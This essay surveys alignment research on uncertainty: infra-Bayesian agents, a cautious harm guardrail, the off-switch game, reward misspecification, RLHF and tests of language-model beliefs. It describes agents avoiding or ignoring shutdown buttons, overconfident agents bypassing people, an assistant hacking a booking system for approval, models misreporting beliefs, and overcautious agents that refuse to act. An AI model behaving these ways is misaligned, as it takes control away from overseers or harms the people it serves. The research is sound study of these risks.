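Robust planning starts from a set that the designer has already chosen. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed mainly by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is about learning which set is right. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a credal set, or a rule that assigns one to each action. Such a hypothesis can be definite about one part of the world and leave the rest open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can describe its own movements and the objects around it with fixed probabilities, but people's behaviour only with a set.

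*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates why this matters with a bet against a skilled predictor called Omega. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega picks one to ask, and the agent can bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong.

Suppose the agent has a single probability distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question, and assumes that its bets affect neither. Whichever question Omega asks, at least one answer has a probability of 0.5 or more, so the agent expects to gain at least 5 cents and bets. But Omega knows the answers and can predict the agent's bets, so it asks a question the agent will get wrong if there is one. The agent wins only when it would have been right about both questions, so its average return is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 dollars.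 An infra-Bayesian agent can include in its beliefs every way Omega might choose the question. Any way of betting then loses money in its worst case, so the agent declines to bet.

An agent can also learn with such hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis is that a lift will work at least 80% of the time, whatever people do, and the other is that a ramp will. Neither covers anything else. The robot can use the lift and switch to the ramp if the lift's success rate falls clearly below 80%. If either hypothesis is true, the robot will eventually succeed about 80% of the time or more, without learning to predict people.

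### What researchers have proved

The guarantees limit regret, which here means the total reward an agent could have guaranteed itself by knowing the true hypothesis from the start, minus the total reward the learner actually receives. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved the first such limits for bandit problems with credal sets. For a large class of problems, regret after T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, falling about tenfold when the number of rounds increases a hundredfold.

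Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to tasks with many steps, provided that the task has finitely many states and actions and restarts after each episode. They also improved the previous limit for such tasks from about T^(2/3) to about √T, though their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case, in which actions and outcomes are points inside balls and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking an action to its average outcome. The learner repeats the action with the best apparent guarantee until the results contradict its current model, then revises the model. It needs only about log T revisions. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a limit of about T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T. But small changes to the problem, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (a higher-dimensional triangle),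 make learning NP-hard, even when planning with a known hypothesis is easy.

These results still assume that at least one hypothesis is true, meaning that whatever happens stays within its limits. This is much easier to satisfy than ordinary realizability, but a hypothesis broad enough to be safe may guarantee very little. For example, the hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward. The proofs also assume that a bad choice in one round or episode doesn't reduce what the agent can guarantee itself in the next, so they don't cover a robot that could fall down a staircase and break.

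### A first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple problems with no changing state. In one test, the agent chooses between two levers that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. If the world is risky, the 0.7 lever also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, and plans for the worse of the two cases.

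Regret in the table is the shortfall compared with an agent that knows the true world.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Typical (median) regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

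When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. However, Aryal and colleagues tested only priors of 1% and 99%. The reported regrets imply that the trap goes off in about 1% of pulls, which lowers the average reward from the better lever by 10. A Bayesian agent that knew which lever paid more would therefore avoid that lever if the agent gave the risky world a probability above 4%. In this test, a moderately cautious prior could have provided most of the protection.

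### A guardrail that consults cautious theories

A designer can also use several hypotheses about the world to check an agent's actions rather than to choose them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The guardrail uses the highest estimate from any hypothesis that is still plausible, because averaging over hypotheses could hide a serious risk that only the true one predicts.

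It decides which theories are plausible as follows:

1. Rank the theories by their posterior probability.
2. Add up the probability of each theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Keep the theory if its own probability is at least a fraction α of that total.

Suppose α is 0.05 and there are four theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share of the running total | Kept? | Probability of harm |
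|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | Yes | 0.02 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes | 0.40 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | No | 0.90 |

The average probability of harm is about 0.06, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action at a threshold of 0.1. The cautious guardrail uses theory C's estimate of 0.40 and blocks it.

The main result holds for any δ between 0 and 1. If α is less than δ × P(true theory), where P is the prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

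true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

The proof uses the fact that if the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability does not increase on average. The chance that this reciprocal ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of multiplying a stake by 20. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. Since δ times the prior is more than α and the running total is never more than 1, the true theory then always passes the test.

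The result doesn't require observations to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees. It does require ordinary realizability, meaning that the true theory must be on a countable list. It also assumes the guardrail can calculate the posteriors accurately. Bengio and colleagues list both as problems for future work, and suggest that theories describing only part of the world might remove the need for a complete true theory.

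The designer also has to choose α without knowing the true theory's prior. If that prior is 0.1 in the example above, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.005. The guardrail then keeps theory D, which raises its estimate of harm to 0.90. If the prior is one in a million, α has to be below 0.00000005.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit problem with ten options, in which too high a reward causes an explosion that ends the game. The agent considered 1,024 equally likely reward rules, so 95% confidence would require α to be below about 0.00005. The guardrail prevented most explosions when α was close to zero, but it also rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were common. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average.

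Keeping several theories also helps when the data so far cannot distinguish between them. For example, the theories "harm has occurred" and "the system has recorded harm" make the same predictions until the recording fails. If α is small enough, the guardrail will probably keep both. It can then block an action that would tamper with the record, provided that the first theory counts tampering as harm.

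### Too much caution

The infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 in mostly safe worlds shows how much reward an agent can lose through caution. The better lever's average reward was 0.4 higher per pull, so this regret equals 99 pulls of the worse lever. The agent would not take a small risk even where 99% of worlds were safe.

A wide enough set can stop an agent from acting. If the microphone's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.85, the worst case is always that the sounds carry no information. Opening the door then has a worst-case payoff of −45 however many sounds agree, so the agent never opens it. One remedy is to drop members of the set that fit the evidence badly. If the agent drops any accuracy that makes the sounds less than 5% as probable as the best-fitting accuracy does, it opens the door after eight agreeing sounds. But this brings back the risk of dropping the true accuracy,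 and the designer has to choose the cut-off.

For the guardrail, Bengio and colleagues suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates harmless actions. They leave open how to limit the loss of usefulness when an agent is too cautious.

### Evidence that widens uncertainty

Evidence can widen a credal set's range of probabilities, which is called dilation. Suppose a fair coin toss decides where the tiger goes, so the agent's belief that it is on the left is exactly 0.5. The accuracy q of the agent's new microphone could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, because someone may have crossed its wires. If the microphone indicates left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is q, so the belief widens to a range from 0.1 to 0.9. If it indicates right, the probability is 1 − q, which has the same range, so the agent knows before listening that either result will make it less certain.

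Critics object that such an agent might pay to avoid free information. Suppose a ticket costs 4 dollars and pays 10 if the tiger is on the left. Before the agent listens, the ticket has an expected profit of 1 dollar. After either sound, its worst-case expected profit is 0.1 × 10 − 4 = −3 dollars, so the agent declines it. The agent would therefore pay up to 1 dollar not to hear the sound.

Defenders reply that the wider range is correct, because the sound means little to someone who doesn't know how the microphone is wired. The agent can also avoid the loss by choosing a complete plan before it listens. If it plans to buy the ticket whatever it hears, its expected profit is 1 dollar for every value of q.

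Infra-Bayesian updating builds this reply into the agent's beliefs. When an observation rules out a possibility, the agent keeps a record of what its plan would have earned there. Suppose the plan is to buy the ticket after either sound, and the microphone indicates left. For each value of q, the agent evaluates the purchase as

0.5 × (10q − 4) + 0.5 × (6 − 10q) = 1.

The first term is the profit after the sound the agent heard, and the second is the profit it would have made after the other sound. If the agent declines now, the first term becomes zero and the worst case is −1.5, when q is 0.9. The agent therefore buys the ticket, as planned. The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's choices depend on events that it knows did not happen.

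### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational agents should have single probabilities. Suppose an agent's probability of rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and someone offers it two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses 10 dollars if it rains and wins 15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins 15 dollars if it rains and loses 10 if it doesn't.

Accepting both bets guarantees a profit of 5 dollars. A maximin agent that considers each bet alone rejects both, because the worst-case expected value is −5 dollars for A and −7.50 dollars for B. An agent with a single probability p accepts A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. Elga concluded that no rule for acting on a range of probabilities is satisfactory if it allows an agent to reject both.

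A maximin agent that knows both bets are coming can avoid the problem by looking ahead. It will accept A because it knows it will then accept B, which turns a worst case of −5 into a certain gain of 5. The argument is stronger when the second bet is a surprise, because the agent will already have rejected A and will then reject B. It misses a certain gain but doesn't lose money, and an agent that is 80% sure of rain would miss the certain gain too, because it would accept only B. The same caution protected the agent from Omega, so whether caution helps depends partly on whether the person offering the bets knows more than the agent does.

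### Who chooses the set?

A credal set replaces one number that the designer can't justify with limits that may be just as hard to justify. In the tiger problem, the lower limit of 70% determines when the agent opens the door, and the upper limit of 85% has no effect. If the designer reduced the lower limit to 68%, the worst-case expected reward for opening the door after three sounds would fall from +2.0 to −0.4, and the agent would wait for a fourth.

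The designer can answer this objection by calculating the limits from data. If the microphone is right in 14 of 20 tests, a standard 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 0.46 to 0.88. That interval includes 0.50, so the agent would never open the door. If the microphone is right in 140 of 200 tests, the interval narrows to about 0.63 to 0.76, and the agent opens the door after five agreeing sounds. The designer still has to choose the confidence level, and a higher level makes the agent wait longer.

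## What if the agent is wrong about the people it serves?

In most of the examples so far, the designer wrote down the agent's rewards and the agent was uncertain only about the world. But designers often can't write down exactly what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats this as the normal case, in which the true reward function is too complex to codify and the agent optimises an approximate proxy instead. Some researchers therefore give the agent a prior over what people want and have it update that prior by observing how people behave. The likelihood in Bayes' rule is then a model of how people turn their preferences into choices, and that model can be wrong too.

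### Treating behaviour as evidence

In an assistance game, a person and an agent share one reward function, but only the person knows it at the start. The agent infers it from what the person does. The usual likelihood model assumes that the person is noisily rational, so that better options are more likely but mistakes happen:

P(choice c | preferences θ) = exp(β × value of c under θ) / Σ exp(β × value of c′ under θ)

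The sum covers every option c′ open to the person. The number β represents how reliably the person chooses well. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is very high, the person almost always picks the best option.

Suppose a hospital robot thinks a nurse is equally likely to care more about quiet or about speed. The nurse sends it down a quiet corridor, which is worth 1 more than the fast one to a nurse who prefers quiet and 1 less to a nurse who prefers speed. If the robot assumes the nurse's reliability, β, is 1, its belief that the nurse prefers quiet rises to 0.73. If it assumes β is 3, that belief rises to 0.95. A robot that overestimates the nurse's reliability therefore becomes too confident too soon, as the tiger agent does when it overestimates its microphone's accuracy.

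Some choices reveal little about a person's goal even when the person never errs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if the best action for the person's true goal is also best for another goal, seeing the person take that action can't make the agent certain of the true goal. Suppose the true goal has one best action and the other goal has two, including the same one. Seeing the person take the shared action raises the agent's belief in the true goal from 50% to only 67%.

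### A stated reward is also evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same idea to the reward function that a designer writes. They treat it as an observation about the reward the designer intended, made with a particular training environment in mind. Their likelihood model is

P(stated reward | intended reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β × V),

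where V is the average intended reward of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training. Designers therefore tend to write rewards that work well in training, but a stated reward is weak evidence about situations that never came up there.

In their example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and penalises it for crossing grass. The training map contains only targets, grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. Any reward or penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the robot's belief about lava stays at its prior. Suppose each step has a penalty of 1. A short route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and a long route takes seven steps and avoids it. The robot considers three rewards for entering lava equally likely:

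| | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −14 | −4 | +6 | −4 | −14 |
| Long route | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

A robot that maximises expected reward takes the short route, just as it would if lava were known to be harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward function, much like the maximin agents in the previous section. In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally, even when it had no feature that identified lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier had first labelled every square as a target, grass or dirt.

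The worst-case rule also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method assumes that the designer's errors are random rather than systematic, and that the robot's hypothesis space contains something close to the intended reward. The researchers suggest that a robot could use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether an agent that is uncertain about people's preferences would let them switch it off. In the game, the agent can take an action immediately, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and let a person either allow it or switch the agent off.

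Suppose the agent thinks the action is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −3 otherwise. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. If the person always judges correctly, they allow the action only when it is worth +2, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. In general, the agent's incentive to defer is

E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the value of the action and π(U) is the probability that the person allows it. With a person who always judges correctly, this is never negative.

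If the person errs 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.96, and the agent should still defer. The result changes if the agent is too confident:

| Agent's probability that the action is worth +2 | Act | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.59 |
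| 0.95 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

If the person misjudges the action 10% of the time, an agent whose prior makes it wrongly certain that the action is worth +2 will act without deferring, because it expects 2 from acting and 1.8 from deferring. If the correct probability of +2 is 0.6, acting is worth 0 on average, which is 0.96 less than deferring. The agent can make this mistake without being certain, since it bypasses the person whenever its probability of +2 is above about 93%.

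An agent is sometimes right to override a person. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Making an agent as uncertain as possible about what people want doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent then can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In the researchers' simulations, this loss of usefulness was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from.

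*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any beliefs about the action's value and any pattern of human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the problem as a game in which the person signals their preferences to the agent. It concludes that an agent serving an imperfectly rational person remains under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what that person wants. Representing uncertainty isn't sufficient, however, because an agent in the table that is 95% sure still bypasses the person.

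### A bug in the reward function

The guarantee for a person who never errs also depends on the agent interpreting their instructions correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which a programming error makes the agent misinterpret them. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for the assistance-game approach.) An agent chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct and tells the agent what to do.

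The programmer has a 10% chance of having typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign. A faulty agent calculates that the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that plan whatever the person says. In 5% of games, the agent is faulty and the plan is a disaster. These games alone contribute −2.5 to the average payoff, which is about −1.05 even if the person gives the best possible orders.

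Carey then tries several remedies, starting with a shutdown button that the person can use before the harm occurs:

| Change to the design | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey the button | A faulty agent ignores it |
| The agent is hard-coded to obey the button | The person can get an average of 0.9 |
| It is hard-coded to obey, but can avoid the button | A faulty agent avoids it |
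| It also gets a large reward for shutting down | Working agents shut down too, so the average is 0 |
| It is instead compensated for what it loses by shutting down | Works if avoiding the button has a small cost, but fails if it brings a small gain |

The 0.9 comes from ordering the safe plan and then a shutdown. A working agent completes the safe plan for a payoff of 1, and a faulty agent starts the risky plan but shuts down before doing harm.

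The off-switch theorem assumes that the agent updates correctly on the person's behaviour, so these examples don't contradict it. Carey objects that a shutdown button is most useful when something else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the whole prior and reward function being right. Carey suggests a small separate module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and that the agent has no incentive to disable. The third and fifth rows show that it is harder to ensure the agent has no such incentive than to make the module verifiable.

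### When should an agent disobey?

People give mistaken orders, so an agent that works out what they want can sometimes do better by disobeying. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved that an optimal agent with a correct model never does worse, on average, than one that follows every order. Its long-run advantage is greatest with people who make many mistakes, although it learns their preferences more slowly.

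They then simulated agents with wrong models. An agent whose model left out features that the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient one. Suppose the nurse orders the hospital robot to take the middle-length of three corridors because it is quiet, but the robot can represent only a preference for shorter or longer routes. Neither preference would favor the middle corridor, so the robot treats the order as a mistake. An agent whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more often than one with the correct model, and eventually performed just as well.

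An error about the person's reliability, β, was harmless for agents that used the preferences with the highest likelihood, because changing β rescales the estimated preferences without changing their ranking. The same error can change what a fully Bayesian agent does, because β also determines how much weight the agent gives the person's orders relative to its prior.

Milli and colleagues also tested a way to detect missing features. The agent obeys the first ten orders and estimates the person's preferences from each order separately. If it has the right features, each order should nearly always be the best action under the estimate made from it. If too many orders fail this test, the agent keeps obeying. This method improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

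Carey points out an error that this test would miss. Suppose the agent's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The agent predicts the person's orders perfectly and passes the test, but then carries out the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the agent may never obey an order to do so.

### Options the person never had

The likelihood model also needs a list of the options the person was choosing among. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging. Suppose that someone who sees both packets would choose the expensive one 90% of the time if they like flashy packaging, and 10% of the time if they prefer value. The robot's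 belief that the shopper likes flashy packaging rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after one purchase, and to 0.99 after two. It should have stayed at 0.5, because the shopper saw only the expensive packet each time.

The researchers simulated people demonstrating routes through grid worlds containing lava, and gave the robot wrong lists of the routes those people could take. Regret in the table is the average reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the correct list. A negative figure means the robot earned more reward with the wrong list.

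| Was the best route available to the person? | The robot's list of routes | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds extra ones | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | Adds extra ones | 0.23 |
| No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change the robot's plan enough to matter. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. Suppose a person can take only two routes, both through lava, and chooses the slightly better one. Suppose also that the robot's list leaves out the worse route and includes several better ones that the person couldn't take. The chosen route is then the worst on the list, so the robot infers that the person likes lava.

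Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes the last row less likely. But the inference still isn't safe. The peanut example belongs in the fourth row because the robot adds a packet that the shopper never considered. The experiments used only 24 trials per row, with mostly random lists, so they don't show how often each error occurs with real people.

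### When no hypothesis explains a correction

An agent may be able to notice that it doesn't understand someone. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot infers the person's preferences together with β, which measures how closely the person's actions follow those preferences, instead of fixing β in advance. Suppose a person guides the robot's arm along one of 100 possible paths. Under a particular preference and a high β, that path has a probability of only 0.0001. If β is zero, every path has a probability of 0.01, so the observed path is 100 times more likely. When the best-fitting β is low for every preference the robot can represent, that is evidence that none of those preferences is right. The robot can then ask for clarification or leave its plan unchanged.

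The team asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it moved a cup of coffee to a table. The robot could represent preferences for moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. When the task was to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct preference. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, a preference the robot couldn't represent, it had low confidence in every preference it could represent.

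The method failed when the two tasks looked alike. From a different starting position, some movements away from the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred the wrong preference. A larger hypothesis space makes this more likely, because some hypothesis usually fits the movements. So the extra features that made Milli and colleagues' agents more obedient could also make it harder for a robot to detect that it is still missing a feature.

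Bobu's team also studied physical corrections. In one example, a person pushed the robot's arm to keep a mug upright, but the robot's model included only the distance to the table. With a fixed β, the robot wrongly changed its estimate of how much that distance mattered, and its movements became erratic. When it estimated β from the corrections, it mostly ignored them, so it avoided this error but still didn't learn to keep the mug upright.

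### How a small error can become a large one

Inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that its standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications, so it matters how much accuracy they need. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank plans. A distance of 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the opposite ranking, and most pairs are close to 0.5. They prove that:

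- an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can make the inferred reward nearly the opposite of the true one;
- an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition model can produce a distance of at least 0.5;
- an error in β does not change the ranking.

The second result holds because some rewards cancel out at one discount factor but not at another. Suppose an observer assumes that a person's discount factor is 0.91 when it is really 0.90. A reward function might give a reward of 1,000 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,099 for leaving it one step later. At 0.91, the penalty is discounted to about 1,000 and cancels the reward, so the person's behaviour gives the observer no reason to reject that reward function. At 0.90, the penalty is discounted to about 989, so each visit appears to bring a gain of about 11. If both amounts were a thousand times larger,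 the false gain would be about 11,000.

The first result has a simpler explanation. Suppose β is 1 and one option is worth only 0.01 more than another. A noisily rational person chooses it 50.25% of the time. If the observer records 49.75%, it infers the opposite preference. The distance measure ignores the size of the rewards, so this small error counts as a complete reversal even though the person barely prefers one option to the other.

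These are worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions, however implausible, is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the agent to simple reward functions might rule out the worst pairs, but that this helps only if the true reward function is one of the simple ones. They recommend using inferred rewards cautiously and combining behaviour with other evidence.

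### Human feedback for language models

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the process described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score well. The standard likelihood model is the noisily rational formula with two options:

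P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B))).

This assumes that people can judge what they are comparing. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) describes a hypothetical user who asks an AI assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation, but the user sees only a successful booking and approves. If users prefer this outcome to an honest refusal 90% of the time, the formula gives it a reward 2.2 higher, and more comparisons of the same kind only make that estimate more certain. A better likelihood model would include the fact that users couldn't see the hacking, so their approval is not evidence of whether they would accept it.

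Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, argues that keeping a distribution over reward functions would solve part of the problem. If people liked some answers that contained emojis, the system could assign some probability to other explanations instead of adding emojis everywhere. But uncertainty doesn't correct feedback that is systematically biased. For instance, someone with an addiction may approve of answers that encourage it even though they want to quit.

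*AssistanceZero* (2025) proposes assistance games as an alternative to RLHF. The assistant has no incentive to deceive people for approval, because its performance depends on their true reward rather than their feedback. The paper shows that complex assistance games can be solved in practice. However, the assistant has to predict how people will respond to it, and the models used for this in earlier work could differ greatly from real behaviour. An assistant that wrongly assumed users could see the hacking would still take their approval as evidence that they wanted it.

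*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance game represents uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one at all. The paper adds that a reward function inferred from people's behaviour may stop applying once the AI system has changed their surroundings.

Language models may already contain much of the missing knowledge about what people want. Dragan describes asking one whether it would make people merely think they were happy if improving their lives were too costly. It answered no when asked for a yes or no with an explanation, but yes when asked for only a yes or no.

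## How can we find out what a trained agent believes?

A designer who builds the tiger agent by hand can look up its listening accuracy in a table. Someone who trains a neural network on the same task gets a long list of weights, none of which is the probability that a sound is correct. The network may still behave as if it had such a probability, and its developers may need to know what it is. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The assistant may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the patient, and the two faults need different remedies.

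### The same choices fit different beliefs

Suppose an agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays a prize if a lift works and a ticket that pays the same prize if it doesn't. The obvious explanation is that it considers the two outcomes equally likely. But it might instead give the lift a 2/3 chance of working and value the prize half as much when the lift works:

2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 × 1.

Expected utility multiplies each probability by a utility, so choices reveal only the products. In the tiger problem, an agent that is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left expects −6.5 from opening the right-hand door. An agent that is only 50% sure expects the same if it values every outcome 1.7 times as much when the tiger is on the left and 0.3 times as much when it is on the right:

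0.5 × 17 − 0.5 × 30 = −6.5.

The two agents also agree on the value of opening the other door, of listening, and of doing nothing, so an observer could not tell them apart by which of these actions they choose.

Savage's theorem (see the first section) derives a single probability function by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. Experimenters who pay people under a proper scoring rule also assume that people prefer more money. Yamin and colleagues point out that such assumptions are hard to justify for a language model, and that it is hard to offer one a credible reward. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that even with such assumptions, an observer may be able to assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts completely at random.

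### Comparing stated probabilities with decisions

Yamin and colleagues test whether a language model's stated probability could be the belief behind its decisions, whatever its utilities are. They describe a patient and ask for the probability of a disease. They give the same description and ask for a decision in a separate conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second. The researchers know whether the patient had the disease but don't tell the model.

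If a model's stated probability that a patient has a disease is its real belief, its diagnosis should add no information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.30 for each of 200 patients, and 60 of them are ill. It diagnoses the disease in 100 patients, of whom 45 are ill, compared with 15 of the other 100. The diagnoses therefore contain information that the stated probabilities leave out. Predicting the disease from the stated probability alone gives an average squared error of 0.21. Using the diagnosis as well reduces this to about 0.19, an improvement of 11%.

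Decisions should also shift as the stated probability rises. The researchers divide the stated probabilities into five groups, from lowest to highest, and look for a set of utilities under which the model moves steadily towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill.

Both requirements hold for any agent that chooses its actions with probabilities q(a) that maximise

Σ q(a) × EU(a) − C(q),

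where C is a penalty that makes the agent's choices partly random. With one choice of C, this is the noisily rational model from the previous section. Other choices give agents that avoid departing from a default policy, or that plan for the worst case. The utilities may depend on the action and the disease, but not on the patient's description. Otherwise an observer could explain any behaviour by supposing that the model simply likes whichever action it takes for each description, without any beliefs about the disease.

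### How large the discrepancies were

The researchers used four diagnostic tasks. Two came from real data on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two from Bayesian networks that a paediatrics expert had built for fever and crying in children. For each task, they asked the model about 200 cases, five times each. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test because the decisions contained some extra information. The table shows how much the decisions improved predictions of the disease.

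| Model | Average over four tasks | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 14.6% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair for the averages, but on heart disease even GPT-5 with high reasoning left out nearly as much as the model in the invented example. Part of the discrepancy may be noise, because the stated probabilities varied with a standard deviation of about 0.10 when the researchers repeated a question. If these answers scatter around a stable belief, a decision based on that belief will contain information that any single answer lacks.

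The models did better on the second test. Decisions clearly moved with stated probabilities in nine of the 16 combinations, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the requirement. In the other six, the evidence was too weak to show a steady shift.

The researchers also told the models that their answers would be scored by squared error. This changed most models' answers no more than repeating the question did, but Llama's typically moved by 0.22. They also checked whether the probability a model gave for a disease equalled the weighted average of the probabilities it gave for patients with and without some further attribute. All the models often failed this check, including those whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities well.

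### What passing the tests cannot prove

A model that passes both tests behaves like some near-rational agent that believes the stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to failing to disprove the statements than to proving them, and warn that a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

A model could pass these tests even if it always stated the opposite of its belief, saying 0.9 when it believed 0.1. The stated probability would still contain everything the model knows about the disease, and its decisions would still shift steadily as that number changed. It would therefore look like an agent that believes its statements and prefers wrong diagnoses. A researcher could rule this out by assuming that the model prefers correct diagnoses. But a model that always states half the odds it believes would also pass, and that distortion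 is much harder to exclude. Comparing its statements with the true frequencies would show that they were too low, but not whether the model believed them.

### Inferring a prior by repeated prompting

A model's answer to a question depends on both its prior and the information in the prompt. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method from psychology to separate the two. To infer a model's prior for how long men live, they proceed as follows:

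1. Tell the model a man's current age and ask it to predict how long he will live.
2. Pick a new age at random between 1 and that prediction.
3. Ask again in a new prompt, with the new age, and repeat.

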